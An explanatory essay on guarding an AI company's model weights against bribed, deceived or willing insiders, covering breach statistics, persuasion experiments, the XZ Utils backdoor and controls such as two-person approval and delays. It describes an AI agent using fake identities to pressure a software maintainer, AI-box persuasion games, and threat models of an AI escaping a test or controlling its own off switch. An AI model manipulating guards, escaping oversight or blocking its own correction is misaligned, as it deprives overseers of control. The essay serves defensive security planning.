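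Attackers can bribe people who already have access to a system. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy records that the staff had permission to see, covering nearly 70,000 customers. Bribery can also fail, as it did in 2020, when a Tesla employee in Nevada reported a $1 million offer to install malicious software and the FBI arrested the man who made the offer.

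An insider can choose to steal files without any outside attacker being involved. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about its AI chips into a notes app on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A US jury convicted him in January 2026.

In practice these categories overlap, since someone who takes a small bribe can later be blackmailed over it. But only someone who has been deceived would stop if they learned the truth, so warnings and identity checks can prevent deception. Guarding against the other four requires limits on what one person can do alone.

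### Are people the weakest point?

Security professionals often call people the weakest link. Verizon's report is the usual source for this claim. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025:

| What Verizon counts | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Human element, at any stage | 62% | All breaches |
| Credential abuse, such as using a stolen password, at any stage | 39% | Breaches other than errors and insider misuse |
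| Software flaw as the way in | 31% | Breaches other than errors and insider misuse |
| Credential abuse as the way in | 13% | Breaches other than errors and insider misuse |

The 62% and 31% in this table measure different things, so they don't show that people cause twice as many breaches as software. The 62% covers every breach to which a person unintentionally contributed at any stage, while the 31% covers only breaches that began with a software flaw. A breach can be included in both figures, for example if an attacker enters through a software flaw and then uses a stolen password. The 31% is also calculated from a smaller set of breaches, and is equivalent to about 28% of all breaches.

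The "human element" category also differs from what its name suggests. DomainTools reproduces the components from the 2025 edition: credential abuse appeared in 32% of breaches, social engineering in 23%, errors in 14% and interaction with malicious software in 7%. These overlap, so they add up to more than that year's total of 60%. The largest component, credential abuse, is the misuse of passwords and other credentials, which a thief can often get from an infected computer without talking to anyone.

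However, the figure leaves out malicious insiders. SANS Institute's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* explains that Verizon stopped counting them in the 2024 edition because organisations handle malicious staff differently from staff who make mistakes. Insiders, including careless ones, appear in 12% of the breaches in the 2026 edition, but Verizon classifies only 3% as misuse of privileges. The 3% figure is probably an undercount, because an insider who copies files they are allowed to open may leave no evidence.

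The human element doesn't seem to include slow patching either, although people decide when to install a fix. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

In Verizon's data, credential abuse, phishing and pretexting together make up about 35% of attackers' first steps, slightly more than the 31% that exploit software flaws. Verizon says on its website that hackers are shifting from tricking people to exploiting systems, and the share for software flaws did rise, from 20%. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, but it would have fallen only to 16% if Verizon had not begun to list pretexting separately. Phishing stayed at 16%, and pretexting reached 6%.

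The evidence doesn't show that people are always the weakest point. Attackers take the easiest route, so each year's breach figures reflect which routes were easiest for that year's attackers against that year's victims. The data also end before the AI models of 2026 made software flaws much easier to find. They come from ordinary organisations, where most attackers wanted money. A government that wants an AI company's weights might spend far more than those attackers did on recruiting an insider.

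### What training achieves

In a study published in 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego tested whether training helps employees resist phishing. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of the university's health system. They randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training, which appeared when someone clicked on a phishing link, or to a control group that received none.

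Trained employees' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained employees. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent less than a minute on the training page. The wording of the message mattered far more than the training. About 2% of recipients clicked on a fake request to update an Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a fake notice of a change to the holiday policy.

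These rates are dangerous because the attacker can write to everyone and may need only one click. If the AI company's dozen administrators behaved like the hospital's employees, and each clicked independently of the others, the chance that at least one would click would be 20% for the password message and 99% for the holiday message. If each administrator had a 10% chance of clicking on a typical message, training that lowered this by 1.7 percentage points would reduce the chance of at least one click from 72% to 65%.

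Administrators are probably more careful than the average hospital employee, and a click doesn't always lead to a break-in. The trial tested the kind of training that companies commonly use, so a better course might do more. But the trial is still strong evidence against relying on training as the main defence.

### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and skilled people persuade others, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

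The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
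| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

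The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can make. It made about 37 checkable claims in a normal conversation and 12 when slowed down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell when a partner was saying false things.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

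Most of these effects faded. In a survey taken a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. This fading does little to protect the AI company, because a persuaded administrator has to copy the weights only once.

The experiments provide much less evidence about how an administrator under orders to refuse would respond. The participants had agreed to a paid conversation and lost nothing by changing their minds. An administrator who hands over the weights could lose a career and go to prison, and can end the conversation or ask a colleague. Moving someone 13 points on a scale of political agreement is very different from persuading them to commit a crime. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and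 that AI may not have the same advantage over people the audience already trusts.

In the 2000s, Yudkowsky played a series of games that are the closest thing to a test of whether an AI could persuade someone determined to refuse. He took the part of an AI locked in a computer and tried, by text, to talk a volunteer into releasing it. The volunteers knew his aim and could win by refusing until time ran out. He reports winning three of five games, but he never published the conversations, and the volunteers had much less to lose than a real guard would. The games suggest that a firm intention to refuse isn't always enough, but five games are too few to show how often it fails.

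### The XZ Utils backdoor

Attackers can also spend years earning trust. XZ Utils is a free file compression program that many Linux systems include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for most of its history. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, including the right to publish new versions.

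In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor, part of which was hidden in files that looked like test data. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ Utils, so the backdoor would let the holder of a secret key run any command on them. The Linux distributors' systems worked as designed, because the new version came from someone with the right to publish it.

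Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins on his machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few machines in ordinary use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many investigators suspect that whoever was behind Jia Tan also controlled the complaining accounts, but that has not been publicly established either.

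A campaign lasting more than two years takes people a lot of effort, but an AI agent could run many such campaigns at once. In August 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. One refusal is weak evidence of how often the method would work. If each campaign had a 2% chance of success, an attacker who ran 200 independent campaigns would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. But the campaigns would probably not be independent, because maintainers who shared their experiences might recognise the pattern and warn everyone else.

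Unlike the AI company's administrators, Collin worked alone and unpaid, and could hand over control without anyone else's approval. Neither his case nor AISI's finding shows how well an organisation with vetted staff and enforced procedures would resist.

### If all the software were secure

In 2022 James Koppel, a researcher on programming tools, asked how much AI risk would remain if people solved software security. He thought unhackable systems were possible because someone has to introduce each flaw. He asked others to assume that important applications had almost no vulnerabilities and that most old software and embedded devices had been replaced with something equally secure, and to ignore hardware attacks such as Rowhammer.

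Several people answered that hardly anything would change, because people already talk one another past security measures and a superhuman AI would be better at it. One cited Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligence could manipulate people in ways they wouldn't understand even after someone explained what had happened.

Others thought that secure software would help a great deal but would not be enough. One argued that an early, dangerous AI would probably be excellent with text and code but much weaker in the physical world, so secure software would remove its greatest advantage. The AI could still try to improve its robotics, but physical experiments take time no matter how intelligent the experimenter is.

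A more specific reply was that security gives people more time in two situations. In one, a leading laboratory pauses to make a powerful AI safe, and a thief steals the unfinished system and runs it. In the other, an AI that is still weaker than people escapes from a test before anyone notices that its goals are wrong. Preventing either one depends on guarding a few laboratories well, not on securing the whole internet. The same person said that some military researchers already work in isolated buildings where guards search them for USB sticks on the way out.

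Some people rejected Koppel's premise. A security professional with 25 years' experience wrote that skilled testers with enough time almost always gain full control of a real organisation's systems, often through a carelessly stored password or a bad setting that no proof about the software would cover. Another reply was that secure software could make matters worse, because it might prevent people from using weak, controllable AI to stop a dangerous AI.

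Much of the disagreement concerns substitution. Let s be the share of successful AI attacks that would use a software flaw, and t the chance that an AI without such a flaw would succeed some other way. Secure software then reduces the number of successful attacks by the fraction

s(1 − t).

If s is 70% and t is 60%, the reduction is 28%. If t is 20%, the reduction is 56%. Pessimists assume t is close to 100% because they think somebody can always be fooled.

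That assumption overlooks how secure software limits what an attacker gains by fooling one person. In an ordinary company, an attacker who fools a receptionist can often use software flaws to get from the receptionist's computer to the administrators' accounts. If the software has no such flaws, the attacker gets only the receptionist's permissions. To go further, the attacker has to fool one of a few particular people, whom the company can protect much better than its whole staff. So t depends partly on how the company divides its permissions, but nobody has good evidence about the value of t for a superintelligent persuader.

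### Keys that cannot be phished

A fake login page works because people can type a password, or a six-digit code from a phone, into the wrong website. A phishing-resistant key, which is a small device or a chip in a phone, prevents this. When the user logs in, the website sends a random number, the browser adds the website's actual address, and the key signs both. If the page is fake, the signature contains the wrong address and the real website rejects it, even if the user doesn't notice the fake.

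Training is meant to reduce how often employees fall for phishing, but hardware keys can protect a system even when they do. In 2022, attackers sent employees of two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, text messages with links to fake login pages. They got into Twilio. At Cloudflare, three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't use them because every employee needed a hardware key to log in.

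An attacker can still call the help desk, claim to have lost the key and ask for a new one. Verizon notes that it is hard to train support staff not to help a manipulator, and that preventing this takes business rules as well as advice about suspicious emails. The company could require people to collect replacement keys in person. But a key proves only who is giving a command, so it doesn't protect against persuasion, threats, bribes or willing insiders.

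### Narrow privileges

At the start, all twelve of the company's administrators could copy the weights. If each had an independent 1% chance a year of doing so for an attacker, there would be an 11% chance each year that at least one did. If only two of them could copy the weights, the chance would be 2%. The other ten can look after servers, accounts and billing without access to the weights. The company can also let one person copy the encrypted weights and another control the key, so that neither has both.

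Companies often give people more access than they need. Verizon found that fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts took almost eight months. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* identifies excessive privileges and poor authentication as weaknesses that continue to help attackers who abuse credentials. Excessive permissions also make bribery more attractive, because a bribe can buy more access.

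The few people who keep access need closer scrutiny. Gekker and colleagues treat vetting these staff as a joint task for governments and companies, because AI companies face hostile states that none of them can handle alone. Vetting can reveal debts or a false identity, but it can't predict which employees someone will threaten next year.

### Two people instead of one

The company could also require two administrators to approve every copy of the weights. Suppose that an attack on one administrator succeeds with probability p = 1%. If the two fail independently, the chance that both approve is

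p² = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. The second person makes the attack a hundred times less likely to succeed.

But the two may fail for the same reason. A forged order from the chief executive could convince both, or the second could approve whatever the first has signed. Let c be the chance of such a common cause, and q the chance that one person fails for a separate reason when there is no common cause. Then

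p = c + (1 − c)q

and the chance that both fail is

c + (1 − c)q².

If half of the 1% comes from common causes, c is 0.5% and q is also about 0.5%. The chance that both fail is then about 0.503%, or 1 in 199. The second approver has only halved the risk. The next table keeps each person's own risk at 1% and changes only the common part:

| Chance of a common cause | One approver | Two approvers | Three approvers |
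|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

A third approver adds almost no protection when most failures come from causes that affect all the approvers. Making the second approver more independent helps more, for example by choosing someone from another team who has a different manager and confirms the request with its supposed author through a separate channel.

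The rule for choosing approvers matters too. If any two of the twelve administrators can give approval and the attacker can approach all of them, the chance of finding two who fail is about 0.6%, even if their failures are independent. This is 62 times the risk with a fixed pair. The company can prevent much of this by choosing the second approver at random and treating any refused request as an alarm, so that the attacker can't keep asking until somebody agrees.

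Two-person approval works against all five routes, because a briber must find two people who will take the money and a willing insider needs an accomplice. An administrator who is threatened can also truthfully say that they can't act alone. The drawback is that work stops when nobody is available to approve it.

### Delays

A delay gives people time to change their minds or raise the alarm. Suppose that every request to copy the weights waits three days and that ten colleagues receive a notice. If each has an independent 10% chance a day of reading the notice and objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The notices only help if they go to a mailbox that people read.

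During a three-day delay, a deceived employee may speak to the colleague the attacker impersonated, and the police may find an employee who has been kidnapped. The delay also weakens the appeals to urgency that many frauds depend on. It is less effective against a patient insider, who can submit the request as part of an ordinary backup.

The company needs to act fast in some emergencies, but attackers will look for the emergency procedure that skips the delay. The company can decide which commands to delay based on what they do. Commands that make the system safer, such as cutting its network connection or cancelling a key, can take effect at once on one person's authority. Commands that release something irreplaceable should wait. A deceived administrator could then switch the service off but couldn't give the weights away.

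### Removing the people

Nobody could sell the authority to copy the weights if nobody had it. Some systems already remove part of their administrators' authority. In 2024 Apple described servers for its AI features that have no remote login for administrators, so even Apple's staff can't log in to read a customer's request. The AI company could similarly have software make encrypted backups of the weights on a fixed schedule, with no command that exports a readable copy.

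This moves trust to the people who design the software, approve its updates and manufacture its chips. They can still be bribed or threatened, but they have fewer chances to act, and others can inspect their work before it is used.

Removing everyone who could intervene would be a mistake, because those people can also correct the system. When an attacker exploited the code of The DAO, a blockchain investment fund, in 2016, no manager could override the code. Investors got their money back only because the code also held the stolen funds for several weeks, during which most of the people who ran the Ethereum blockchain agreed to change its records.

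An AI administrator can't be kidnapped and has no debts, but attackers can deceive it with crafted text and practise on a copy. If the company used two copies of one model as its two approvers, a message that fooled one would probably fool the other, so c would be close to p and the second copy would add almost no protection. Two different models would be better, though models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. A person and a model are a better pair than two people or two models because they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

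Another reason to keep human operators is that the AI itself may have the wrong goals. If it controls its own permissions, backups and off switch, nobody can correct it unless it lets them. To limit what staff can give away, the company can allow a few people, with different managers and in different places, to stop the system or restore an earlier version, without giving any of them a way to take the weights out. An attacker who corrupts one of these people can interrupt the service, but the others can restart it.
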